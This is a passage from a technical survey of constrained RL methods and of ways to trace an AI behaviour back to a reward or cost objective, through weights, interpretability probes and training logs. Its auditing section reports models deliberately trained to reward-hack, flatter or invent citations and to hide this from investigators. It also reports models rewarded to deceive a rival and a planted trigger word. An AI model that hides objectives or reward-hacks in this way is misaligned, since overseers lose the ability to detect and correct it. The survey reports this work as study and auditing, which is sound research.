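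CUP (constrained update projection) is closer to PCPO in outline. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) first improve the policy for reward, which may break the constraint, and then project it back into the safe region. They use first-order optimizers, without linearly approximating the constraint or inverting $H$.

Belouadah's group combines a running multiplier with a correction calculated at each step. CSPO's effective multiplier is

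$$\lambda_{\mathrm{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, c)}{\|b\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the violation to correct and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the two-weight example, with cost 0.5 above the limit and both $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ at 1, the effective multiplier is 2, the same cost weight as under projection. With slack, the added term vanishes but $\lambda$ remains, so a complete log needs both.

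CSPO also clips the cost loss in the right direction. It takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped cost terms, so clipping limits updates that lower cost, which it does not do in the published Safe RLHF formula.

### Where the approximations break down

CPO and PCPO treat cost as a straight-line function of the weights, which is accurate only for small steps. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one CPO update can exceed the limit:

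$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less, and $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. In the CPO experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.995 and $\delta$ was 0.01, so the bound allows the policy to exceed the cost limit by about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. To guarantee an excess below 1, $\epsilon_C$ would have to be less than 0.0002. The limits in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10, so the experimental results support CPO's safety during training more than the bound does.

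Zhang and colleagues attribute CPO's errors to limited samples, the approximations to the objective and constraint, and the approximate inversion of $H$. These errors can push a policy over its limit, and CPO then needs further updates to recover. Achiam's group also found that noisy estimates of the cost advantage could make the cost gradient look much too large and lead to unsafe steps. They created a safety margin by adding the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the agent's cost. CPO nearly satisfied the true constraint without this margin, and the margin removed almost all of the remaining violation.

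A policy may also start above its limit. Yang and colleagues criticize CPO's recovery step because it ignores reward, which can slow learning. CPO's problem becomes infeasible only at larger violations, not whenever the current policy violates the constraint, as they write. In the table, CPO still finds an ordinary solution at 0.5 above the limit and needs the recovery step at 1 above. PCPO always returns to the approximate limit but may have to leave the trust region to get there. At 1 above the limit, its step has length 1.58. Larger violations require longer steps, which make the straight-line approximation less reliable. Yang and colleagues' worst-case bounds also loosen as the violation grows.

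CPO's recovery updates are driven only by cost, like the cost-only updates in LPPG-RL, so a developer can label them in a log. FOCOPS has no separate recovery step. Its theory assumes that the policy starts within the cost limit. In two of the test environments the policies started over the limit, and the rising multiplier brought them back within it.

### Evidence from control tasks

The experiments by Achiam's group best isolate the effect of recalculating the multiplier at each step. They compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that had the same trust region and final check, so the methods differed mainly in how they set the multiplier. A point mass, a four-legged "ant" robot and a simple humanoid earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. The point mass and the ant also did the task with apples and bombs.

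CPO kept cost close to the limit throughout training. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often overcorrected or undercorrected on the way. When the ant learned to run in a circle, at around update 350, its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could respond. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but substantially reduced its reward.

The researchers also tried fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. In the ant's circle task, a penalty of 1 produced a policy that pursued reward while incurring very high cost, and a penalty of 5 produced one that never learned to earn reward. The earlier proof of identical weights applies most easily to fixed penalties, because the multiplier on cost stays constant.

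Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had over 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over four tasks. They ran each method five times per task. Two were the circle and apple tasks, and in the other two the agent controlled traffic lights in a grid of roads or a fleet of autonomous vehicles at a bottleneck, with limits meant to keep traffic fair. For the same reward, PCPO accumulated 66 times less violation than CPO in the circle task with a point mass and 15 times less in the apple task with a point mass.

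These figures mostly compare one projection method with another. The charts for the ant and traffic tasks include CPO but leave out the Lagrangian and fixed-penalty methods, so the evidence that PCPO beats penalties comes from the point-mass task. There, the Lagrangian method was too conservative and its cost fluctuated. The fixed penalty came close to satisfying the constraint and earned slightly more reward than the Lagrangian method, but finding a good penalty value took considerable effort. Zhang and colleagues say that PCPO's published results don't consistently beat CPO's.

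Projection by ordinary distance between weights satisfied the constraint more reliably than projection by KL divergence, but KL projection gave steadier gains in reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six simulated robots with speed limits and on two circle tasks. They compared it with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which replaces PPO's clipping with a trust region. The table gives the average reward over ten runs and, in brackets, the average cost as a percentage of the limit.

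| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,291 (95.8%) | 1,586 (104.6%) | 1,406 (97.2%) | 1,830 (99.6%) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,141 (99.7%) | 1,622 (108.5%) | 1,471 (98.7%) | 1,612 (100.2%) |
| Hopper | 1,434 (98.2%) | 750 (105.8%) | 1,167 (97.1%) | 1,953 (98.9%) |
| Humanoid | 471 (93.8%) | 4,062 (95.5%) | 3,953 (78.6%) | 4,530 (92.5%) |
| Swimmer | 29.7 (100.8%) | 21.2 (116.5%) | 20.3 (97.4%) | 31.9 (103.1%) |
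| Walker2d | 2,074 (99.8%) | 1,153 (98.7%) | 1,040 (95.4%) | 2,486 (99.2%) |
| Ant, circle | 637 (100.8%) | 417 (100.8%) | 391 (100.0%) | 966 (99.8%) |
| Humanoid, circle | 1,025 (100.6%) | 698 (99.2%) | 671 (95.8%) | 1,106 (99.8%) |

Only CPO kept its average cost within the limit in every task. But PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than CPO in five of the eight tasks and never exceeded the limit by as much as 1%. It earned only about an eighth of CPO's reward on the humanoid with a speed limit, though. FOCOPS used a running multiplier and earned the highest reward in seven tasks, so good performance doesn't depend on solving for the multiplier at every step.

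Other groups have reached similar conclusions about CPO. Belouadah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Ray, Achiam and Amodei in which simpler first-order methods matched or beat trust-region methods such as CPO. Achiam was also lead author on the CPO paper. Belouadah's group reports that in its own navigation and locomotion tests, CSPO returned to safety faster than earlier penalty and Lagrangian methods and earned more reward within the limit.

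### A limit at every state

The constraint in CPO and PCPO applies to the average over whole episodes, so it doesn't show which situations need caution. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) breaks it into a separate condition for each state, using a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory that here tracks how much of the cost allowance remains.

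They tested two ways to enforce the conditions. One projects the policy's weights, and with a particular approximation it reduces to CPO without the final check. The other adds a safety layer that replaces the policy's proposed action with the nearest action that satisfies the condition for that state. If the layer and its cost estimates are still available when the policy runs, a developer can compare the proposed and corrected actions to see exactly where the cost condition changed the action.

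In simulated robot tasks, projecting the weights and adding a safety layer both quickly brought cost below the limit, while cost under the Lagrangian method hovered around it. The safety layer often learned faster and violated the limit less than projecting the weights. Chow and colleagues had searched for a good starting multiplier for the Lagrangian method, because too large a value made it overly cautious and too small a value allowed more violations. They tested a PPO-based version of CPO that omits the final check, so the results don't show how the original CPO would have done.

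The advantage was less clear in a navigation task where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles too hard. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal more often than the Lagrangian method, but every method ended training above the cost limit. Chow and colleagues then put the safety-layer policy on a real robot, which traveled 500 meters through an office and avoided furniture and people.

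### Which methods have reached language models

CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP and CSPO come from research on control tasks, and the papers that introduced them don't test them on language models. Language-model developers have instead used penalties, either fixed or adjusted during training, as in the Safe RLHF and Safe RLHF-V experiments.

Scale is one likely reason. The ant's policy in the CPO experiments had about 4,500 weights, so $H$ had about 20 million entries. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$. CPO and PCPO avoid storing the matrix by using an iterative method, but each update still needs many extra passes through the network. FOCOPS and CUP don't need these extra passes, so they would be easier to adapt.

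A developer who trains with a penalty can still get some of the information they would log when training with projections. They can use PCPO's formula to calculate the $\kappa$ that a projection would have used, given the reward and cost gradients for a batch and the current distance from the limit. Comparing this $\kappa$ with the $\lambda$ used in training would show when the penalty was stronger than the limit required. Using the identity matrix for $H$ and $L$ avoids the slow matrix inversion, and the calculation doesn't change the policy.

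## What can be read from the finished weights?

Logs of multipliers and gradients exist only if the developer keeps them. An outside investigator may have only the finished model. They would then have to rely on interpretability research, which studies how a network's internal computations produce its behavior.

A policy's weights contain a lot of information. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the language model Claude was asked to name the Atari games that four policies had been trained on with PPO, given their weights and a description of their inputs and actions. It identified Pong and Freeway in all five attempts at each and Breakout in four of five, but it got Ms. Pac-Man wrong. Claude based its correct answers on which actions the output layer separated and which few inputs had unusually large weights. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*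 (2026), a language model was asked to predict from their weights how small game-playing networks would act after each of 15 possible histories of an opponent's moves. It got all 15 actions right in 34 of 36 replies.

These experiments recover what a network does, or which task it learned. They don't address which of several rewards reinforced a behavior.

### Representing harm, producing caution and learning from cost

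An investigator studying the assistant that asks before deleting files might find that it represents harm, meaning that its internal activity differs reliably between harmful and harmless requests. The investigator might also find a component that produces the caution, by switching it off and seeing that the assistant stops asking. Neither finding shows which objective reinforced the behavior. For that, the investigator would have to show that the cost signal created or strengthened the component.

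The two-weight policy from the equal-weights proof takes risk as an input, so it represents risk by design. The weight $b$ connects risk to caution, and changing $b$ from 0.25 to zero lowers the probability of caution on the risky prompt from 0.68 to 0.62. An investigator can confirm both facts from the finished policy, but can't tell from it whether helpfulness ratings produced all of $b$, as in History 1, or the cost signal did, as in History 2.

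### Harmfulness and refusal in chat models

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of harmfulness and refusal in three finished chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes for a token at each layer. They did this at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that chat systems add after the user's text to mark the end of the turn.

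Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, so to tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues examined cases where the models made mistakes. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states for harmful requests that a model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. The hidden states therefore mainly reflected harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse at the last formatting token. When the researchers left out the formatting tokens, Llama3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%.

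They then subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction", and calculated a refusal direction in a similar way. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made Llama3 refuse up to 94% of them, while adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused much less refusal than the refusal direction.

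To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction, the models began to answer "Certainly" about harmless requests, but they generally still answered "No" when the researchers added the refusal direction.

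Zhao and colleagues' results are good evidence that the models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions and that both affect behavior, but they don't show where either direction came from. The researchers worked with models that other developers had already trained, so they couldn't vary the rewards or check a conclusion about reward sources against a known answer. They didn't track the harmfulness representation through training, which they leave to future work.

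Separate directions could exist even if training had used only one reward. A language model reads about crimes, accidents and poisons during pretraining, and may learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before any reward training. A single combined reward could then connect this concept to refusal. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness barely changed.

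Separate directions can also reflect different inputs. Suppose one scorer rewards clarifying questions about both recipes and file deletions. The policy may learn a separate direction for each topic because the two kinds of prompt activate different parts of the network. An investigator could correctly link one direction to file deletions but wrongly assume that it came from a cost model.

### Comparing models before and after training

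Comparing a model with its earlier version helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. One tool for this is a crosscoder, which learns a common set of features for two models so researchers can see which features both models use and which belong mainly to one. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions tuned by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces the tool use that a 3-billion-parameter model learned from reinforcement learning to one feature. Such a comparison can show that reinforcement learning strengthened a component, but if training added several rewards together, it doesn't show which one was responsible.

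Two models can also differ internally even if they learned from the same preferences. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six algorithms, using versions of the same preference dataset. They then tested how well a linear classifier could distinguish preferred from rejected responses using the models' internal states. GRPO made the responses easier to distinguish and PPO had little effect, while direct preference optimization made them harder to distinguish on two of the three models. These differences came from the training method, not from separate helpfulness and harm signals. Some of the internal changes may reflect general damage, since one algorithm lowered a Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12.

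The closest comparison of separate objectives uses reward models instead of policies. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. They had the training data and knew which objective each model had learned. In each model, they switched off the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. Accuracy fell by 12 points on harmlessness tasks in the harmlessness models and by 7 points on helpfulness tasks in the helpfulness models.

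The two objectives' sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. The mixed models also depended most on the neurons in both sets (see the table). If each objective had its own neurons, an investigator might be able to divide a mixed model between them.

| Neurons switched off in the mixed model | Change on harmlessness tasks (points) | Change on helpfulness tasks (points) |
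|---|---|---|
| In both sets | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Only in the harmlessness set | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Only in the helpfulness set | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-objective models into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions. The agreement score was −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the score for shared neurons was close to zero, so the evidence that they carry conflicting information comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks.

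The objectives were trained on different subsets of the data, so a "harmlessness neuron" might just respond to the topics in the harmlessness subset. The researchers also selected neurons by how active they were, not by how much training had changed them. Switching off the neurons whose activations had changed most from the base model had less effect than switching off the ones selected by activity. The neurons that matter most for a behavior are therefore not necessarily the ones that preference training changed most.

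### Searching for a planted objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or behavior and ask investigators to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) did this with a model trained to pursue high scores in ways its developers would not want (reward hacking) and to conceal that objective. Three of the four investigating teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had different levels of access, so this result doesn't show what they could have learned from the weights alone. Their task was also different from deciding which of two reward signals had reinforced a behavior, because they only had to name an objective.

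Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models with 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They planted the behaviors with supervised fine-tuning, then trained the models to be less likely to disclose them. An investigating agent that did not know which behavior had been planted questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied text for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

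Tools that inspect or modify a model's internals helped less, and their effect depended on the model's training. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

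Training history clearly affected what the agent could find. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. But the groups had trained on different texts, so the difference in success could reflect those texts as well as the training method.

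An investigator can learn from a finished model what its training inputs looked like. One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behavior through ordinary conversation. When a tool had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model. If an investigator also knew which scorer had rated which prompts, such clues could help identify the source of a behavior.

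These models may be unusually easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than broader training, in which behaviors emerge more gradually.

### Inferring the reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a policy's behavior. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used PPO to make the models' text less toxic, with a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the original models and fitted a new reward function that scored the non-toxic outputs higher.

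The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. They also worked as training signals. On one test, the smaller model's toxicity ratio fell from 0.0559 to 0.0405 with the recovered reward, compared with 0.0419 with the original reward. But the researchers had chosen pairs that differed in toxicity, so the method didn't have to identify toxicity as the objective.

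Behavior also didn't show whether the single scorer used in training had worked more like a penalty for harm or a reward for harmlessness. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight recovered reward functions that performed about equally well. Three mainly penalized toxic sentences, three mainly rewarded non-toxic ones, and two did neither in particular.

Some of the same researchers later tried to measure this uncertainty. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. They score a response by a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\theta$, and model the probability that it ranks above another response as

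$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \sigma(\alpha\,\theta^\top \Delta\phi)$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The distribution narrows as more pairs arrive. The method can also flag prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable.

Their experiments infer one reward at a time. With two scorers, $\theta$ would become $\theta_r - \lambda\theta_c$, and the data could determine only this difference. Suppose there is one feature, $\lambda$ is 1, and both weights have independent standard normal priors. Even if unlimited data fixed the difference at exactly 0.6, the best estimates would be 0.3 for the reward weight and −0.3 for the cost weight. This even split would come entirely from the priors, and each weight would still have a standard deviation of 0.71.

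Bou and colleagues also use an approximation that treats the weights as independent. With two scorers, the estimated uncertainty about each weight would keep shrinking as data accumulated, even though the data could never separate the two weights.

Activations can provide more detail than outputs. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used probes, simple models trained on a network's activations, to estimate the feedback an output would have received during training. They compared the estimates with the true feedback. If the feedback was a combined score, a good estimate would still not show how much each scorer contributed.

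### Exchanging the reward labels

A decisive control would change which scorer supplied the reward and keep everything else the same. Suppose researchers train four policies from the same starting weights, with a fixed $\lambda$, to ask more clarifying questions. Policies 1 and 3 see the same recipe prompts, with the same random draws and combined advantages at every step. Policies 2 and 4 are matched in the same way on file-operation prompts. The researchers then test a method that has learned to associate recipes with helpfulness and file operations with cost.

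| Policy | Prompts where asking was reinforced | Scorer responsible | The method's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recipes | Helpfulness | Helpfulness (right) |
| 2 | File operations | Cost | Cost (right) |
| 3 | Recipes | Cost | Helpfulness (wrong) |
| 4 | File operations | Helpfulness | Cost (wrong) |

The exchanged labels show that the method detects the prompts, not the source of the reward. Testing only policies 1 and 2 would not have revealed this, because the method is perfectly accurate on both.

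The equal-weights proof shows that policies 1 and 3 have identical weights, as do policies 2 and 4. Any method that gives the same answer for the same weights must get exactly one policy in each pair right. If it scores above 50%, the answer must have leaked through something other than the weights, such as a file name or a training log.

The proof already gives the result of the exact control, so an approximate version would be more informative. Researchers could use separately trained scorers, imperfect critics and an adaptive $\lambda$, and match the policies' average combined advantages and final behavior as closely as possible. They would repeat the training with many random seeds and hide the labels from the investigator. If the investigator's accuracy were reliably above 50%, that would suggest that this training system leaves a trace of the scorer, perhaps because the cost critic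 makes characteristic errors. Tests with new scorers would show whether the method works beyond the system it was developed on.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this control, even approximately. The nearest comparison, in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), matched behavior instead of combined advantages. It compared models that learned through rewards to deceive a rival with models instructed to do so. When the two kinds of model behaved similarly, a truth probe gave inverted readings on both, so the inversion was not specific to reward training. A provenance test would instead have to vary which scorer supplied the reward.

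## Can training records recover which objective caused a behavior?

A developer with complete training logs can break down the provenance ledger described earlier by objective. For each update, the developer calculates how much each objective's part changed a chosen behavior, then adds up each objective's results over training.

### Calculating the record

Let $f(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability that the assistant asks a question in reply to a particular request. Let $\Delta\theta_{k,t}$ be objective $k$'s part of the change in the weights at step $t$. The objective's entry in the record is

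$$C_k = \sum_t \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot \Delta\theta_{k,t}$$

This extends the ledger's formula to other measures of behavior and other optimizers.

Histories 1 and 2 from the three-history example end with the same weights, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$, so the final logit for caution on the risky prompt is $a + b = 0.75$ in both. Each update's contribution to this logit is the sum of the amounts it added to $a$ and $b$.

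| History | Objective and prompt | Added to $a$ | Added to $b$ | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpfulness, ordinary prompt | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Helpfulness, risky prompt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Helpfulness, ordinary prompt | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Cost avoidance, risky prompt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In History 1, all 0.75 comes from helpfulness. In History 2, 0.25 comes from helpfulness and 0.50 from cost avoidance. With the training record, we can therefore distinguish two histories that we could not tell apart by any inspection of the final policy.

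These figures are exact because the logit is a linear function of the two weights. Most measures of behavior are not linear, and for those the record approaches exactness only as the training steps get smaller. For the log-probability of caution, the entries add up to 0.375, but the true increase is 0.306. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1, they add up to 0.0375 and the true increase is 0.0368, so the error falls from 22% to 2%. A developer can measure this error on any real training step by comparing the sum of the entries with the measured change in the behavior.

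The calculation is a variant of TracIn, a method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) that credits individual training examples instead of objectives. TracIn multiplies the gradient of a test example's loss by the gradient of a training example's loss, and adds up the products over every step that used the training example. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the first-order estimate of each step's effect had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss.

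The behavior can be a pattern across many situations as well as a single response. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose using any differentiable measure of a policy as the target, such as the average probability of an action over a fixed set of situations. For the assistant, the target could be its average probability of asking a clarifying question across 200 ambiguous deletion requests. Rachum and colleagues haven't implemented the attribution method.

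### Dividing a real training step

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracIn's ideal form unrealistically assumes one example per step and plain gradient descent. A first-order record can handle batches of several examples because their gradients add, but an optimizer other than plain gradient descent is a bigger problem.

Most language-model training uses Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients and divides it, weight by weight, by a measure of the gradients' recent size. A developer can keep a separate running average for each objective, and these averages sum to the total. But all the objectives share the divisor, which depends on their combined gradient. On Adam's first step, each weight moves by about the learning rate $\alpha$, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose the helpfulness part of one weight's gradient is 1 and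 the cost part is −0.9. The total is 0.1, so Adam multiplies it by $10\alpha$ to get a step of $\alpha$. The record shows $+10\alpha$ for helpfulness and $-9\alpha$ for cost. Without the cost signal, helpfulness would have moved the weight by only $\alpha$.

The running averages also delay each objective's effect. If the multiplier on cost drops to zero, the cost part of the average shrinks by a tenth per step at Adam's usual setting, so about half of it remains seven steps later. A log of the multiplier alone would not include these contributions.

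PPO's clipping raises a similar difficulty. If the system clips once on the combined advantage, the developer can give every objective zero credit for clipped tokens and divide the credit for other tokens in proportion to the objectives' weighted advantages. This division describes what happened in the run, but it doesn't show what each objective would have done alone, because the objectives jointly determine which tokens get clipped.

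A training record for Safe RLHF needs separate entries for the KL penalty and the training on example text. Each critic learns to predict its reward or cost signal with half of the KL penalty included, so separating the penalty's part of each advantage would require a third critic to predict future penalties.

Except in methods such as GCR-PPO, which already separate the gradients, the record would also require extra backward passes through the network.

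### What happened when researchers traced behavior to rollouts

Researchers have mostly used training records to attribute behavior to rollouts, the responses or sequences of actions that a policy produces during training. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted TracIn to PPO by applying it to one round of data collection and training at a time. The data stay fixed within a round, so TracIn's reasoning applies. They scored each training record by how well its gradient aligned with the gradient of either the log-probability of a chosen action or an estimate of the policy's return.

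The researchers tested the method on six tasks: two navigation games, two classic control problems, highway driving and a walking robot. The records that most harmed learning tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates, such as when the critic had rated a bad move as better than average. In the driving task, the researchers also tracked how the agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were ones that rewarded slowing down or penalized other actions in any situation. Later, they came mainly from situations similar to the one being studied.

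Hu and colleagues then removed harmful records before each update. The filtered runs needed 20% to 67% fewer training rounds to match ordinary PPO, while removing records at random did worse than ordinary PPO. They tried several removal rates for each task and reported the best, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated. When they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to be less toxic, filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter.

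These results show that the scores help training, but not that a high score identifies the cause of a particular behavior. Hu and colleagues say their method lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation. They also used plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam when computing the scores.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution methods on a behavior whose cause is known. Nautiyal trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the association, and the model then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. The attribution methods had to identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

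Nautiyal had confirmed that such rollouts contributed to the behavior in an earlier, closely matched setup. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three random seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts did not change that share.

The BehaviorTrace test suite ranks all rollouts by attribution score and measures what fraction of the top-ranked ones had received the bonus. On each of the three seeds, the best targeted method reached a precision of about 0.4, compared with about 0.09 for chance. But a control that ranked rollouts only by the size of the training step's gradient, with no information about the behavior, did about as well.

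| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. This happened because GRPO makes no update from a group of responses with equal rewards. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so steps with bonus rollouts tended to have larger gradients. All the rollouts in a step also shared one gradient in this test, so no method could tell them apart. Among the early steps that produced updates, every method was close to chance.

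Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each response. By the checkpoint he analyzed, 82% to 93% of the responses contained the word QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, predicted whether a response contained the word at least as well as the gradient methods did. After he controlled for fluency, the direction of the gradient ranked a response with the word above one without it in 49%, 62% and 63% of comparisons on the three seeds, where chance is 50%. On new responses from the second seed's checkpoint, the 62% fell to 53%.

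Nautiyal compared the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone with a target built from places where the word occurred in the model's own responses. The cosine similarity was positive on all three seeds (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30). When he built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero on two seeds and negative on the third. This suggests that attribution should focus on the tokens that express a behavior and measure them in realistic contexts. A made-up word is an easy case, though. A habit such as flattery can spread over a whole response and may leave no comparable signal.

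With an objective-by-objective record, a developer doesn't have to find the responsible rollouts, because the record adds up the contributions of all of them. But gradient size could distort it too. If gradients from the cost objective are generally larger than those from the helpfulness objective, cost may get a large entry for almost any behavior. The developer should therefore also calculate the record for unrelated behaviors, and check whether cost's share for clarifying questions is unusual.

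### Evidence on attribution to objectives

A driving experiment most clearly separates a penalty from the experience it came with. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car with Q-learning, which here stores the estimated value of every action in a table. They logged every update so they could rerun the same log exactly with parts removed. One version left out all the bad experiences, such as driving off the road. Another kept them but removed their penalties.

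On the full route, the original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while both edited versions failed from all 40. The researchers then examined 47 decisions made shortly before an edited version failed. For each, they looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that led the original agent to choose differently. In 46 cases, removing those experiences or their penalties made the original agent choose the same action as the failing version. The median group contained one experience.

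In one case, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead, which had an estimated value 6.14 lower. The researchers traced this preference to an experience in which going straight had taken the car off the road. With that whole experience removed, the agent preferred going straight by 1.49. With only the penalty removed, it still preferred left, by 0.48. The penalty therefore contributed 5.66 to the preference for left, and the rest of the experience contributed 1.97.

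This is attribution to a reward source, checked by exact calculation. It works because each update changes only one entry in the table, whereas an update to a neural network can affect every response. The edits also had little effect in three of the six training stages. On the full route, bad experiences made up 22% of the updates, and Irfan and colleagues didn't compare removing them with removing the same number of ordinary updates.

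For language models the evidence is weaker. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, tried to find out why training from human feedback made summaries less emotional. They divided the training signal into reward, KL penalty and clipping, and concluded that the KL penalty caused about 82% of the negative attribution on emotional words. However, their table gives the positive and negative shares within each component:

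| Component | Positive share | Negative share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to 1, so 82% is the share of the KL penalty's own attribution that was negative. If the three components had equal total attribution, the KL penalty would account for 38% of the negative attribution. Krasitskii and colleagues also changed the penalty's strength directly, and a stronger penalty did make sentiment less varied. This is surprising, because the penalty pulls the policy toward a reference model whose summaries had more varied sentiment. They didn't test their attribution method on a model with a known cause.

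*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an additional model for each reward source. Each model trains alongside the agent on rewards from that source alone and predicts how strongly the source influences an action's value. Like separate critics, these models can help explain what the agent stands to gain or lose, but they don't measure which source's updates changed the policy.

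No published study appears to have tested a training record that tracks each objective separately on a language model where the objective that caused a behavior was already known. Nautiyal's setup could be adapted for this, since the bonus is in effect a second reward source. Researchers could log how much the bonus contributed to each advantage, then check whether it accounts for most of the credit for QZXBT and little of the credit for unrelated words.

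### Effects through later data

A complete and accurate training record can still miss much of an objective's causal effect, because an early update changes which actions the scorers rate later. The earlier case, in which a harm penalty first made questions common, is an example.

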